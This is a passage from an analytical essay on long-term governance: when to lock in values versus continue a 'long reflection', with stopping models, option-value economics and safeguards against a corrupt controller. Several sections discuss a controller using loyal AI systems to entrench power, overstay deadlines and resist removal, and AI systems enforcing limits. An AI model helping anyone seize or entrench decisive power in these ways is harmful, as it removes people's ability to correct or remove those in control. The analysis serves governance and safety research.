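Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is the speed at which people learn from their surroundings, and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its model. If social conditions change at a constant rate, people's values eventually lag behind those conditions by (α + λ)/(λw) time steps. With the default learning speeds, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 20 steps without the assistant's influence, 40 steps if α is 0.1, and 100 steps if α is 0.4.

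The researchers also simulated a sudden, extreme change in social conditions. People recovered quickly if their assistants influenced them weakly, but those under strong influence kept values that were poorly suited to the new conditions. They also kept using the assistants, which still matched their outdated values. In another version of the model, social conditions respond to what people value, so when values change more slowly, institutions do too. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

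These assistants lag behind their users but keep learning. A locked-in doctrine would be more like an assistant that never updates, with λ equal to zero. Values would then change at only w/(α + w) times the speed of social conditions. With an α of 0.1, that is one-third as fast, so the gap between values and conditions would grow forever.

However, E represents what fits society, not what is morally right. Someone in a slave society might fit in better by accepting slavery, and falling behind would then be an improvement. The model therefore shows how AI tied to past values can slow both drift and moral learning, but not how much moral value this would lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence when its user falls too far behind. To do the same for moral learning, a controller would need to know which values people should be moving towards, which the long reflection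 is meant to find out.

An early lock-in might also fail, which would let later generations correct its mistakes. This would reduce the loss, but it doesn't strengthen the case for locking in early, because a lock-in that later generations can undo can't permanently protect anything good.

### The case for locking in early

A founder who could use early lock-in to prevent slavery and torture permanently has a strong reason to do so, since a later ruler might want to bring them back. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people between 1936 and 1938, and a future tyrant with loyal AI systems could do far more harm. Delaying lock-in until philosophers have settled why torture is wrong would give such a tyrant more time to take over.

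The same reasoning applies to decent values in general, so a liberal government might think it reckless to leave the future open. If present values are good enough, guaranteeing their survival could be worth more than the chance of something better.

How much early lock-in would lose depends partly on whether value levels off as resources grow. If it does, the first flourishing solar system might achieve most of the possible value, and billions more might add little. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

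Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two gambles that show why this matters. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table uses illustrative values from their essay. It treats the near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst.

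| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of the worst future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good and bad both level off | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Neither levels off | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Only the good levels off | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Locking in decent values seems like the cautious option, provided they are decent. It looks best if adding more good things eventually adds little value, while adding more bad things keeps making the world worse, because a small chance of dystopia then outweighs almost any possible gain.

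Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that value levels off towards a limit in a way that makes a great future easy to secure. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to approach it. For a great future to be easy to secure, the limit would have to apply only to the difference humanity makes. Even then, if good and bad things count separately and level off at similar rates, a single star system's worth of bad things among all the reachable stars could remove more than half of the future's possible value.

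Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this result. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness, could count as mostly great if it also had one happy solar system. The two philosophers find that strange, and it is a good reason not to rely on this kind of view. Without such a view, the claim that early lock-in secures most of the value is much weaker, but the case for excluding atrocities is stronger, because even small amounts of suffering can then matter a great deal.

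### A doctrine, a few prohibitions or a procedure

A controller can exclude atrocities without locking in all its values. If the council locked in a full doctrine, its answers to all five questions in the earlier example would become permanent, and the eventual value would stay at 27%. If it instead locked in only its prohibitions against causing suffering, and reflection then raised the other four factors to 90%, the eventual value would reach 59%.

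It could also lock in a procedure for changing the rules, such as the two votes fifty years apart, but people could follow the procedure correctly and still vote for an atrocity. A few prohibitions could limit what the procedure may approve. A society with this arrangement could serve as a viatopia, a society on course for a good future. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes viatopia as temporary, but the procedure could be permanent.

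Prohibitions are safest when people with very different moral views would accept them. Such people would probably accept a ban on torturing people for entertainment, but they would not all accept a permanent ban on settling other stars. Some environmentalists would welcome that ban, while other people would see it as a waste of almost everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a broadly liberal society could ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

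Even a narrow ban requires difficult judgements. To ban the torture of digital minds, the council would have to decide which systems can suffer, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system will ever be conscious. A ban that covered too few systems could permit enormous suffering, and one that covered too many could prevent harmless uses of computers. The council should therefore leave the definition open to correction, even if it makes the ban itself permanent.

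In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill warns that committing at first only to minimal moral norms could lead inexorably to a more thorough lock-in. Enforcing a ban on torturing digital minds might require inspectors to examine every powerful computer. The council could later use the same inspectors to enforce the rest of its doctrine.

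## Weighing longer reflection against earlier lock-in

Even if the council makes only a few prohibitions permanent, it has to decide when to settle everything else. Waiting lets people correct more mistakes, but it also makes custody more likely to fail in the meantime. A simple model of this tradeoff can give the best time to stop. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

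### The best time to stop

As before, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Let V₀ be the value of locking in now. Suppose that each year of reflection closes a fixed proportion, k, of the remaining gap between what the controller would lock in and the best feasible future. Locking in after T years of successful custody then yields:

L(T) = 1 − (1 − V₀) × exp(−kT)

If V₀ is 0.2 and k is 1% a year, L reaches 0.51 after 50 years, 0.71 after 100 and 0.89 after 200. Progress slows because the formula assumes that people correct the easiest mistakes first.

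Custody survives for T years with probability S(T) = exp(−hT), where h is the hazard rate. If custody fails, the future is worth D. The expected value of planning to lock in after T years is therefore:

E(T) = S(T) × L(T) + (1 − S(T)) × D

To find the best T, differentiate this and use the fact that S′ = −hS:

E′(T) = S(T) × [L′(T) − h × (L(T) − D)]

Since S(T) is always positive, the expected value stops rising when the bracket reaches zero:

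L′(T) = h × (L(T) − D)

The left side is the gain from another year of learning. The right side is the chance that custody fails in that year, multiplied by the resulting loss. If h is 0.1% and D is 0.05, the first year of learning adds about 0.008, while the expected loss is only 0.00015. Learning then slows, and the controller has more to lose as the reflection improves its plans. The two sides are equal after about 223 years, at roughly 0.0009 each.

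Solving the equation for L gives a target. The controller should lock in once the value of doing so reaches:

(k + hD) / (k + h)

If V₀ is already above this target, it should lock in immediately. The table keeps V₀ at 0.2 and k at 1%.

| Hazard rate per year | Value if custody fails (D) | Best time to lock in | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 223 years | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 93 years | 0.45 |
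| 1% | 0.05 | 52 years | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | −1 | 148 years | 0.57 |
| 1% | −0.5 | 6 years | 0.20 |
| 1% | −1 | at once | 0.20 |

If the hazard rate is 1% and D is −0.5, waiting six years raises the expected value only from 0.200 to 0.203. At the same hazard rate, the controller should lock in immediately if D is below −0.6.

The exact lock-in date matters fairly little when the hazard rate is low. With a hazard rate of 0.1% and a D of 0.05, locking in has an expected value of 0.64 after 100 years and 0.68 after 400 years, compared with 0.74 at the best time. Even after 1,000 years, the expected value is 0.40, twice that of locking in now. The date matters much more at a hazard rate of 1%, where the expected value after 200 years is 0.16, less than that of locking in now.

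The highest achievable expected value depends only on the ratio of h to k. If both were 0.1%, the best time to lock in would be after 521 years instead of 52, but the expected value would still be 0.33. AI that made learning ten times faster without affecting the yearly risk would raise the expected value from 0.33 to 0.74 and shorten the best reflection from 52 years to about 22. If AI also raised the yearly risk from drift and every other danger tenfold, the reflection would still be shorter, but the expected value would stay at 0.33.

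The waits in these examples are all far shorter than the thousands of years that Ord and others imagined. At a learning speed of 1% a year, people close almost the whole gap within 500 years, so waiting 1,000 years is best only if the yearly risk is below about one in 2.6 million. If learning is ten times slower, waiting 1,000 years is best at a yearly risk of about 0.045%. A very long reflection therefore makes sense only if the controller is safe and people keep making slow progress on the subject.

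People who think well of present values will also want a shorter reflection. With a hazard rate of 1% and a D of 0.05, the target is 0.525, so someone who thinks present values would achieve 60% of what is possible should lock them in now. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the target rises to 0.91, so the same person should wait.

### What the chance to learn is worth

Economists have studied a similar choice, whether to build on natural land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value, the value of being able to use new information because one has not yet done something irreversible. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible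 decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that people can clear for farming now, clear later or keep. They don't yet know how valuable the forest is. Keeping it yields 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is less valuable. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 in either case.

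Suppose the odds are even and clearing the forest now would yield 200. Keeping it forever yields only 190 on average, so a planner who had to commit now would clear it. Waiting is the best choice because it yields 230 on average, since the planner can find out how valuable the forest is, then keep it if it is valuable and clear it if it is less so.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing when you expect to learn, minus the value of postponing when you don't. In this example it is 230 − 190, or 40. It can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore the new information.

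Acting now can still be the better choice. If clearing the forest now yielded 250, the planner should clear it immediately, even though the quasi-option value would still be 40. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that a positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting, a point another economist had missed. Arrow and Fisher had themselves said that irreversibility alone is no reason to reject a project. Investors often use a related measure, the extra value of being able to wait instead of having to choose now or never. It would be 30 in the first version of the example and zero in the second.

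The stopping model already includes the benefits of learning, because L rises as people learn. Adding a bonus for keeping options open, known as quasi-option value, would count those benefits twice. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value corrects an analysis that ignores future learning, and that a complete analysis doesn't need it.

They also distinguish learning that is possible without development from learning that requires it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. The case for some action now is stronger if acting is the only way to learn.

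During a long reflection, people might need to learn from both argument and experience. Philosophers can examine arguments about population size without settling any stars, but people may not know whether a new form of society is good until somebody has lived in it. Anderson's "experiments in living" are a way of learning from experience. The controller could allow a small settlement that it can recall, without allowing settlement on a large scale. How much it should allow depends on how soon people stop learning anything new from further experiments.

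The controller can also lock in partially. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, ask whether people who expect to learn more should keep more flexibility when they can choose how far to commit. Some earlier economists had found that this principle often fails when benefits are not proportional to the amount invested. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely, and that the exceptions are somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. If they are right, a controller that expects better information should generally lock in less now, all else being equal.

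But all else isn't equal if waiting is itself dangerous. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on prevention may be unrecoverable, but warming may be irreversible too. A controller faces the same tradeoff, because waiting to avoid an irreversible lock-in risks an irreversible failure of custody. The OECD also notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. Someone who thinks people will never make progress on moral questions therefore has no reason to wait for it.

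Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD cites one on Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same may be true of custody, where disagreements about V₀ and D can change the best date by centuries.

### Leaving the decision to successors

The model so far treats the controller as a single decision-maker with a plan. But in a reflection lasting generations, each generation would have to choose between locking in its own conclusions and leaving the decision to the next, which would know more but might have different values.

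*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people routinely make this kind of trade when they delegate decisions to agents whose values differ from theirs. It proposes judging whether an AI system is aligned enough for a particular context, instead of demanding perfect alignment. A generation might similarly accept some difference in values if its successors had learned enough.

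A master's thesis in economics on value drift examines what happens when every generation makes this calculation. In its model, some generation must make an irreversible decision within a fixed number of periods. Each generation wants the decision to fit both the facts and its own preferences, and its loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Knowledge improves over time, but preferences also drift.

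Suppose the founders must either make the decision themselves or leave it to their children, grandchildren or great-grandchildren. Each generation of delay adds 2.5 units of value through better knowledge, but drift removes a total of 1 unit after one generation, 4 after two, and 9 after three.

| Who decides | Gain from knowledge | Loss from drift | Net result for the founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
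| Founders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Children | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Grandchildren | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Great-grandchildren | 7.5 | 9 | −1.5 |

The founders would like their children to decide. But the grandchildren would leave the decision to their own children, for a net gain of 1.5. The children would expect this and still pass the decision on, because a decision two generations later is worth 1 to them. The founders can expect their great-grandchildren to decide, which is worse for them than deciding now, so they lock in their own values, although both they and their children would have preferred to wait one generation.

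The thesis finds that early generations can decide too soon in this way, losing knowledge that could have benefited everyone. In principle, a government could prevent this by paying early generations to wait and taxing later ones, who get to make a decision closer to their own values. This would require transfers across time, perhaps through debt that later generations repay. In the example, the founders could also solve the problem if they could force their children to decide, but the thesis assumes that earlier generations can't bind later ones.

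It also considers random drift, in which every generation has the same values on average but receives its own random shock, for example from political upheaval. A generation then passes the decision on to the next only if its shock is below a threshold. This is worrying for custody, because a generation with unusual values would be the most likely to end the reflection. If each generation had a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 40 generations would exceed it.

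These results depend on the assumption that losses grow with the square of the mismatch in values. If losses grew in direct proportion to the mismatch, everyone would either delegate as long as possible or decide immediately. A larger problem is that the thesis treats all values as equally valid, so a change in values can never be an improvement. Founders who expected some of the change to be moral learning would have less reason to fear it. If they counted only half of each generation's movement as drift, the loss from leaving the decision to their great-grandchildren would fall from 9 to 2.25, and they would wait.

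Philip Trammell, the economist who estimated failure rates for long-lived institutions, modelled value drift as a yearly chance that a philanthropist or their heirs would spend the money on worthless things. That chance adds to the discount rate, and the philanthropist should wait if another year of learning and investment returns is worth more than the combined rate. But he thinks it might be best to spend much sooner if values are certain to change a little every year than if they probably won't change but might change a lot.

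If values change rarely but by a large amount, successors whose values haven't changed still want what the founders wanted, so the founders can trust them to stop reflecting at the right time. If values drift steadily, every successor wants something slightly different and may pass the decision on for reasons the founders would reject, which Trammell describes as a kind of slippery slope. The stopping model represents rare, large failures, so following it may mean waiting too long if the real danger is steady drift.

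Founders might try to protect themselves by keeping the right to end the reflection. *Delegation of Learning*, an economic study of experts who gather information for someone else, finds that the right to stop the expert and make the decision oneself helps when the two sides' preferences differ enough, but can do harm when they are close. A controller that shared the aims of the people doing the reflecting might therefore get better results by giving up its power to interrupt them.

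### When the assumptions change

The stopping model assumes that failure is permanent, that learning can continue all the way to the best feasible future, and that the hazard rate and the value of failure stay constant. The next table shows what happens when each assumption is changed. It starts with a hazard rate of 1%, a D of 0.05, a V₀ of 0.2 and a k of 1%.

| Change to the model | Best time to lock in | Expected value |
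| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52 years | 0.33 |
| People immediately repair half of all failures | 93 years | 0.45 |
| Reflection can never raise the value above 0.5 | 29 years | 0.22 |
| The hazard rate falls to 0.01% after a century | 444 years | 0.38 |
| The hazard rate is either 1% or 0.01%, with even odds | 197 years | 0.52 |
| A corrupt controller locks in half of the value reached so far | 88 years | 0.40 |

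Repairing half of all failures instantly and without harm has the same effect as halving the hazard rate. Real repairs would take time and might require a war. They would also be least likely after the most dangerous failures, since a corrupt controller with loyal AI systems could stop anyone from removing it.

If learning stalls at 0.5, the reflection is hardly worth starting, because the best plan has an expected value of only 0.22, compared with 0.20 for locking in now. A ceiling like this may seem realistic to people who think reflection will correct clear mistakes but leave deep disagreements in place. With a hazard rate of 0.1%, the best plan under the same ceiling would still have an expected value of 0.39.

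Learning could also start slowly. If the first 50 years were spent building institutions and produced no moral learning, the stopping rule would imply locking in at once, because the first year adds nothing. But waiting would still be slightly better, with an expected value of 0.22. The rule compares stopping now with waiting a little longer, so it can miss later benefits.

A falling hazard rate creates the same difficulty. Suppose the first century is dangerous, and the controller then becomes very secure. After 52 years, one more year of reflection isn't worth the risk by itself. But if the controller gets through the dangerous period, it can reflect much more safely for centuries, so the best plan is to wait 444 years. The controller should therefore compare all possible lock-in dates, not just the next one.

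A controller that wanted to stay in power could easily abuse this calculation by claiming, at any time, that the dangerous period was nearly over. The calculation's conclusion also depends on failure being fairly mild. If D were −0.5 instead of 0.05, trying to get through the dangerous century would have an expected value of only 0.03, and the controller should lock in after about six years.

If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the best time to stop is after 197 years, because custody that lasts that long probably has the low rate. A planner who used the average of the two rates would stop after 92 years, more than a century too soon, though in this case the expected value would fall only from 0.52 to 0.49.

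Corruption may end in lock-in, but some of what people have learned could survive. A selfish controller might take half the galaxies for itself and still use good ideas about how to treat digital minds. If it locked in half of the value reached so far, later failures would be less bad than early ones, and a longer reflection would make sense. But later failures could also be worse, because a society that has reflected for centuries may have far more powerful technology, which a cruel controller could use to cause more suffering than it could have at the start.

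The model also treats locking in now as safe, but AI systems might misunderstand their instructions, or the council might leave out a prohibition it should have included. V₀ should include these risks, since it is the average result of trying to lock in now, not the result if everything goes to plan. Comparing a realistic long reflection with a perfectly executed early lock-in favours early lock-in too much.

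### When a bad controller inherits the choice

Keeping options open helps only if someone good can use them. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, makes this objection to the argument that we should prevent human extinction even if the future might be bad, because later generations will know more and can always choose extinction themselves. The post argues that people in the worst futures would probably have neither the ability nor the motivation to do so, because if they had both, those futures would be unlikely to be so bad.

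Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, think most of the expected bad outcomes would come from indifferent or malicious agents controlling the future. They think such agents would make worse decisions about settling space than people could make today. Lukas Gloor adds that if careful and modest altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad futures, so the people best able to change course would also have the least need to.

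The forest example shows how this affects quasi-option value, which is never negative as long as the person who learns also makes the decision. Suppose a new owner may take over the forest before the decision, and would clear a valuable forest but keep a less valuable one. Waiting would yield only 100 on average under this bad owner, compared with 230 under a good one. Clearing the forest now yields 200, so waiting is worse if the chance of a bad owner is above 23%.

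One reader objected that the post's title could make people think that keeping options open doesn't work in general, although the post's argument concerns extinction. The difference matters for custody, where the alternative to waiting is early lock-in. A controller that is already bad would lock in its own bad values, so locking in early doesn't protect against it. Early lock-in helps only if the controller is good now but would later become corrupt, drift or lose its position to someone worse.

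The stopping model partly accounts for the objection, because the controller gets the benefits of learning only if custody survives. But the hazard rate should include only the dangers that waiting adds. A 20% chance that the controller was bad from the start would lower the expected value of every plan without changing the best date, provided that a bad controller would produce an equally bad result whatever date it had promised.

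Another commenter thinks that even a reflection under human control could end terribly, because people might endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders, or accept an enormous risk of suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter argues that keeping options open works best when you will be the one choosing among them, and that humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what you would want. The commenter compares this to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and hold a long reflection to decide on the colour.

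This is a good objection to assuming that reflection always moves L towards 1. Someone who expects reflection to make their ideals less influential should use a lower ceiling for L, or even let L fall over time. But they may not find present values much better, since many people already endorse retribution and accept the suffering of animals. Whether early lock-in helps depends on who would choose the values today.

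Gloor thinks some option value remains. A careful reflection would still leave some risk of terrible outcomes. Later generations could reduce that risk, and they might discover considerations that change how people understand it. He claims that the option value argument has real weight but that some people have greatly exaggerated it.

### Extreme suffering and risk

Views about extreme suffering can change the verdict more than any plausible estimate of how fast people learn. D is an average over every way custody can fail, so a small chance of an extremely bad outcome can dominate it. Suppose one failure in 1,000 leads to a future worth −10,000 and every other failure leads to one worth 0.05. A future might be that bad if the harm from suffering keeps adding up while the value of good things soon levels off. D is then about −10. With a V₀ of 0.2 and a k of 1%, waiting makes sense only if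 the hazard rate is below 0.08% a year.

People who give great weight to suffering need not favour early lock-in, because locking in present values could also cause a great deal of it. Someone who expects today's treatment of animals to spread through space, or expects people to mistreat digital minds, might set V₀ at −0.3. If D is −0.5 and the hazard rate is 1%, the best plan is to wait about 55 years, compared with six years when V₀ is 0.2. The expected value would be −0.07, which is still negative but better than −0.3. The case for waiting depends on how much worse a failed custody would be than the future that people would lock in now.

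Henry shows that the benefit of learning doesn't depend on disliking risk, as do Narain and colleagues. The value scale is defined by gambles between the best feasible future and extinction, so it already accounts for ordinary caution. Someone who maximises expected value on this scale shouldn't add a further penalty for risk.

Some philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, think it can be rational to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One way to do this is to square the probability of the better outcome, so that an 80% chance of success counts as 64%. In the stopping model, squaring S(T) gives exp(−2hT), which is the same as doubling the hazard rate. With a D of 0.05, the best time to lock in falls from 223 years to 162 if the hazard rate is 0.1%, and from 52 years to 23 if it is 1%. A person who cared only about the worst outcome would lock in immediately whenever D was below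 V₀.

However, this assumes that the outcome of locking in now is certain. If a V₀ of 0.2 represents a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of a worthless one, squaring the probability reduces the value of early lock-in to 0.04. Caution then also counts against early lock-in, because the outcome would depend entirely on whether the present generation has the right values.

A controller could also make the worst failures less bad before it decides how long to wait. With a hazard rate of 1% and a D of −0.5, the best plan has an expected value of 0.20. Halving the hazard rate would increase the expected value to 0.29. A prohibition that prevented the worst outcomes and raised D to 0.05 would increase the expected value to 0.33, even if custody failed just as often. But the prohibition would have to keep working after the controller became corrupt, so someone else would also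 have to be able to enforce it.

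## Arrangements that limit the controller

Once the controller is no longer honest, a prohibition, deadline, voting rule or promise to step down can hold only if someone else enforces it. Writers on precommitment, the deliberate restriction of one's own later choices, have studied what makes such restrictions hold.

### Why a promise is not enough

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the social theorist Jon Elster, takes its main example of precommitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. He also tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The plan works because the sailors can overpower a bound man and can't hear the song. Whoever enforces a limit on the controller likewise needs enough strength to do it and some protection from whatever corrupted the controller.

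Elster later revised the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), accepting that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves. Founders who set a deadline 300 years away bind successors who never agreed to it and may know how to remove it.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that courts couldn't force to repay. By the same reasoning, a controller that nobody can sue, dismiss or defeat can't make a binding promise, however sincere it is.

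The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib describe a political version of this problem in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They draw on a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in which a rich elite fears a revolution and offers the poor a share of its wealth. The poor expect the elite to withdraw the offer once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. The elite can prevent this by giving the poor the vote, which is much harder to take back than money.

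A controller's promise to step down can become unreliable in the same way. Suppose a controller values keeping power at 100, stepping down at 60, and being overthrown at 0. If others have a probability p of overthrowing a controller that refuses to leave, staying is worth 100 × (1 − p), so a selfish controller leaves only if p is above 40%. When p is 50%, it might promise to leave, but loyal AI systems might reduce p to 5% by the date of the hand-over, and it would then stay.

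The founders have to bind the controller before it has decisive power. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) warns that whoever controls superintelligence may at some point determine what happens next for the whole world. They could give power back, but only if they chose to.

AI systems could hold the controller to limits agreed in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, and give these systems the military power to enforce it. Such a system could cut off the controller's access to weapons and computers on an agreed date. But anyone who could retrain the system alone would be the real controller, and if nobody could retrain it, any mistake in its instructions would be permanent. It would be safer to let several independent groups change the system only by acting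 together, though this helps only while they stay independent.

### Fixed terms and sunset clauses

A controller can always find a reason to delay the hand-over of power for one more review. A sunset clause, under which a law or institution expires unless people renew it, makes delay harder because the controller has to win a renewal. Without the clause, its critics would have to force a hand-over. Fixed terms for individual office-holders also leave them less time to build corrupt relationships.

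MacAskill suggests sunset clauses for all major new laws and institutions during the transition to advanced AI. The laws and institutions could expire after 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. A limit based on computation would suit a reflection in which AI packed centuries of thought, and perhaps of drift, into a few years. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years and called enforcing it for longer "an act of force and not of right". Jefferson based this figure on mortality tables, which suggested that most adults alive when a law passed would be dead 19 years later.

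Temporary agreements can also be easier to reach. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The best evidence on whether rulers obey a deadline comes from presidential term limits. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, a legal article, describes term limits as precommitments that restrict a society's ability to keep a popular leader. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office. Excluding the strongest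 democracies, about half did. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

These presidents all used legal procedures to get around the constitution, and a controller could copy each of their methods.

| Method | Success rate | What a controller could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the constitution | About 60% | Ask the public to postpone the hand-over |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | Every attempt | Declare that a new reflection has begun |
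| Have a court reinterpret the limit | All but one attempt | Have its advisers redefine a "result" |
| Install an obedient successor | About a third | Hand power to a puppet |
| Delay elections, citing instability | About two-thirds | Declare an emergency |

If a third of incumbents try to stay past their term limit and two-thirds of those who try succeed, about 22% overstay and the limit holds for the other 78%. At that rate, it would hold for ten incumbents in a row only 8% of the time. Excluding the strongest democracies, it would hold for about 67% of incumbents, and for ten in a row less than 2% of the time.

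The vast majority of presidents' failed attempts to extend their rule failed because of widespread popular resistance. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters set fire to the parliament when the president tried to amend the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues note that an amendment is highly visible and gives opponents something to organise against. The founders of a long reflection should therefore require a public vote for any extension and make sure that no adviser or court can grant one quietly. But protests are much less threatening to a ruler whose police and soldiers are loyal machines, so a controller with decisive power may fail less often than presidents have.

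Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return to office later. A ban on consecutive terms also gives other political forces time to grow stronger. Founders could apply this rule to individual controllers, who might serve again after sitting out a term. It can't help with the final hand-over, because there is no office to return to afterwards. A departing controller would then need another reason to leave, such as guaranteed safety and a comfortable life.

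Fixed terms can raise the risk of capture because they bring more successions. With 20-year terms and a 2% risk of capture at each succession, the purpose of custody has only a 36% chance of surviving 1,000 years. A deadline for custody as a whole could also end the reflection before people have finished learning. In the earlier stopping model, though, stopping about a century too soon did fairly little harm when the yearly risk was low.

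### Dividing custody among several holders

Dividing custody is mainly a protection against corruption. Suppose three custodians decide by majority, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance of a corrupt majority is then 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single controller. Shared influences can remove much of this gain. The three custodians might come from the same political faction or rely on AI advisers from the same company. In the table, each custodian still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but some of that chance comes from an influence that corrupts all three.

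| Chance that one influence corrupts all three | At least two corrupt | At least one corrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 8% | 8.1% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the hand-over requires a unanimous vote, a single corrupt custodian could keep custody going forever, which is the weakness Hanson saw in requiring consensus. The last column gives the chance that at least one custodian would block the hand-over. With independent custodians, it is 27%, nearly three times the risk with a single controller. But if any one custodian could end custody alone, one impatient or bribed member could end it too soon.

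The rules could require different numbers of votes for different decisions. Two votes out of three could be enough for the hand-over, while an irreversible act during custody, such as launching a starship, could require all three. A single corrupt custodian could then delay a good launch but could not approve a bad one or prevent the hand-over.

Dividing custody helps only for a while if nobody replaces corrupt custodians. Suppose each custodian has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming corrupt and then stays in office. After 139 years, each has about a 50% chance of being corrupt, and from then on a majority of three custodians is more likely to be corrupt than a single controller. After 200 years, the probability is 69% for the majority and 63% for the single controller.

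Replacing corrupt custodians makes a large difference. If the two honest custodians always noticed a corrupt colleague and installed an honest replacement within five years, custody would have about a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years without a corrupt majority. A single controller with the same yearly risk of corruption would have a 0.7% chance of staying honest that long. If some shared influence also had a 0.1% chance each year of corrupting all three custodians at once, the 50% chance would fall to about 19%.

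Custodians could also fight one another. In 43 BC, a Roman law gave Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus joint power for five years, officially to restore the state. They had many of their enemies killed and later renewed their own term. Octavian then removed Lepidus from power, defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC, and ruled alone for the rest of his life. The three men had a fixed term and a written purpose, but each had an army, and no one else was strong enough to hold them to the agreement.

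The division must therefore be hard for a single custodian to undo. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. He also wants democratic allies of the United States to gain a larger role in making computer chips, which would give them bargaining power. Similarly, each custodian of a long reflection could control something the others need, such as chip factories or launch sites, though a superintelligent AI might help one of them find a substitute.

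MacAskill also prefers a coalition of democracies to a single country. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports his argument that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to all do so. This is reassuring only if one surviving democracy can stop all the others. If stopping them takes a majority, fewer members have to become authoritarian before the coalition fails, and if one member can seize decisive power alone, every extra member increases the danger.

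Dividing control could help people learn as well as keep them safe. MacAskill thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would still have them after reflection. Three custodians with different moral views would have to give each other reasons. But they might also choose to avoid the subjects they disagree about, which could be the ones that most need reflection.

### Outside bodies that can dismiss the controller

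Founders could give a court, an assembly or the general public the power to dismiss the controller. Goldstein and Salib argue for democracy on the grounds that even if voters know too little to choose the best policy, they can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. An outside body could likewise remove a corrupt controller without knowing how the reflection should end.

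Public oversight of the controller works best when the failure is visible. For example, the public could see that a governing council had reserved the best sites on Mars for its members' families. Ideological drift is harder to catch, because the people judging the controller belong to the same society and may have drifted with it.

Courts have a poor record of enforcing term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that only Colombia's Constitutional Court had halted an attempt to overstay, by preventing Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term. Niger's court also tried, but President Mamadou Tandja dissolved it. In 30% of the cases where a president succeeded in overstaying, a court helped. Presidents often influence who becomes a judge, and a controller with centuries in office would have many more vacancies to fill.

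An outside body strong enough to defeat the controller's AI systems could probably also take the controller's place. The founders could make it less dangerous by giving it a narrower power, such as the ability to switch off the controller's weapons but not to use them. Even then, it could blackmail the controller or leave the reflection undefended at a bad moment.

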